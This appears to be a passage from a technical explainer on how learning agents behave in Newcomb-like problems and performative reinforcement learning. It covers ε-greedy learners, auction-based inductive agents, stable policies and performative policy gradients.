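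If the predictor knows only the policy, leaving is no longer best. A softmax learner could settle on saying each number half the time, which earns 1 a round on average. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on that mix, and when it experiments with the unexpected number it earns 3, which can make it switch. But Bell and colleagues derived conditions on how often such a learner can take each action in the long run. If it keeps taking several actions, each in a fixed share of rounds, those actions must pay equally well when it is fully committed to them. Another action can't stay rare if it would pay more than these both as an experiment and as a full commitment. Committing to either number pays −1, and leaving always pays 0. So if the frequencies settle and the learner keeps experimenting, it must end up leaving almost every time.

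*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learner that avoids such losses without randomness. In every round, many hypotheses bid in an auction, and each recommends an action and promises a reward. The winner determines the action, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money.

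They tested the idea on a simplified Adversarial Offer. The first option pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, so it pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. If a hypothesis recommends the first option with a promised payoff of 1/2, the agent always receives that payoff by following the recommendation. They proved that the share of rounds in which the agent takes the second option goes to zero.

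The same agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Bell's learners cannot settle on taking one box while they keep exploring, but the results are compatible because the predictors differ. In this agent's version, the predictor foresees the actual choice, so an agent that tries taking both boxes finds the opaque one empty. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that simple reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected reward.

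Oesterheld and colleagues also question whether an agent should aim for low regret when its policy affects its rewards. In one of their examples, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes both earns 1/4 and has no regret, so minimising regret would mean earning less.

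Their guarantee is weak in matching pennies, where it ensures only −1, the payoff a player can secure without randomising. If tossing an unpredictable coin is one of the options, the agent learns to earn at least the coin's average payoff of zero. They think artificial agents can almost always randomise, since to predict them an adversary would need the program's code, the exact state of the machine and any outside input, such as a video stream. Even so, they don't want a theory of rational choice to require randomising.

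### Stable policies and the best policy

Researchers have since studied similar environments under the name performative reinforcement learning. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (*Performative Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) call a policy stable if it is the best policy for the environment that results from using it. When there is only one state, a policy is stable exactly when it is ratifiable. They showed that an agent reaches a stable policy by repeatedly retraining on the changed environment, provided that it optimises a slightly modified objective and the environment doesn't react too sharply to small changes in the policy.

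Many predictors react sharply, including the seller who empties both boxes at any sign that the agent will toss a coin. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, in prediction problems, learners with low regret can reach stability under much weaker assumptions if one picks at random among the successive models they produce. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that only part of this result carries over to agents whose actions lead from one state to another. A mixture of policies can always become locally stable, which is judged by weighting each state by how often the agent currently visits it. But in some environments every mixture does worse than some other policy, which may gain its advantage by reaching states that the agent rarely visits.

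A stable policy can also be a bad one. In Bell's version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the prediction, so even a mixture of policies is stable only if it always takes both. To do better, an agent has to estimate how its rewards change with the whole policy, which Bell and colleagues mentioned as a possible solution. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent compared policies in this way, but it already had the correct model.

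Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) developed a learning method for this purpose in *Performative Policy Gradient*, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same goal. An ordinary policy-gradient method changes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward in the current environment. Basu and colleagues add two terms to account for how the change will affect the rewards and the movement between states. In Newcomb's problem, the average reward of 5 + 5p rises with p, so a learner that followed this slope would learn to take one box.

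They illustrate the difference with a bank that approves loans by credit score and whose approvals gradually shift the whole population's scores. In their simulation, a bank that allowed for this shift earned more than one that set its threshold for the original population. Their method also earned more than two stability-seeking methods in standard test environments. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It allows an error of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives each round relative to the one before. If no single reward exceeds 1, the largest possible total reward is of the same order.
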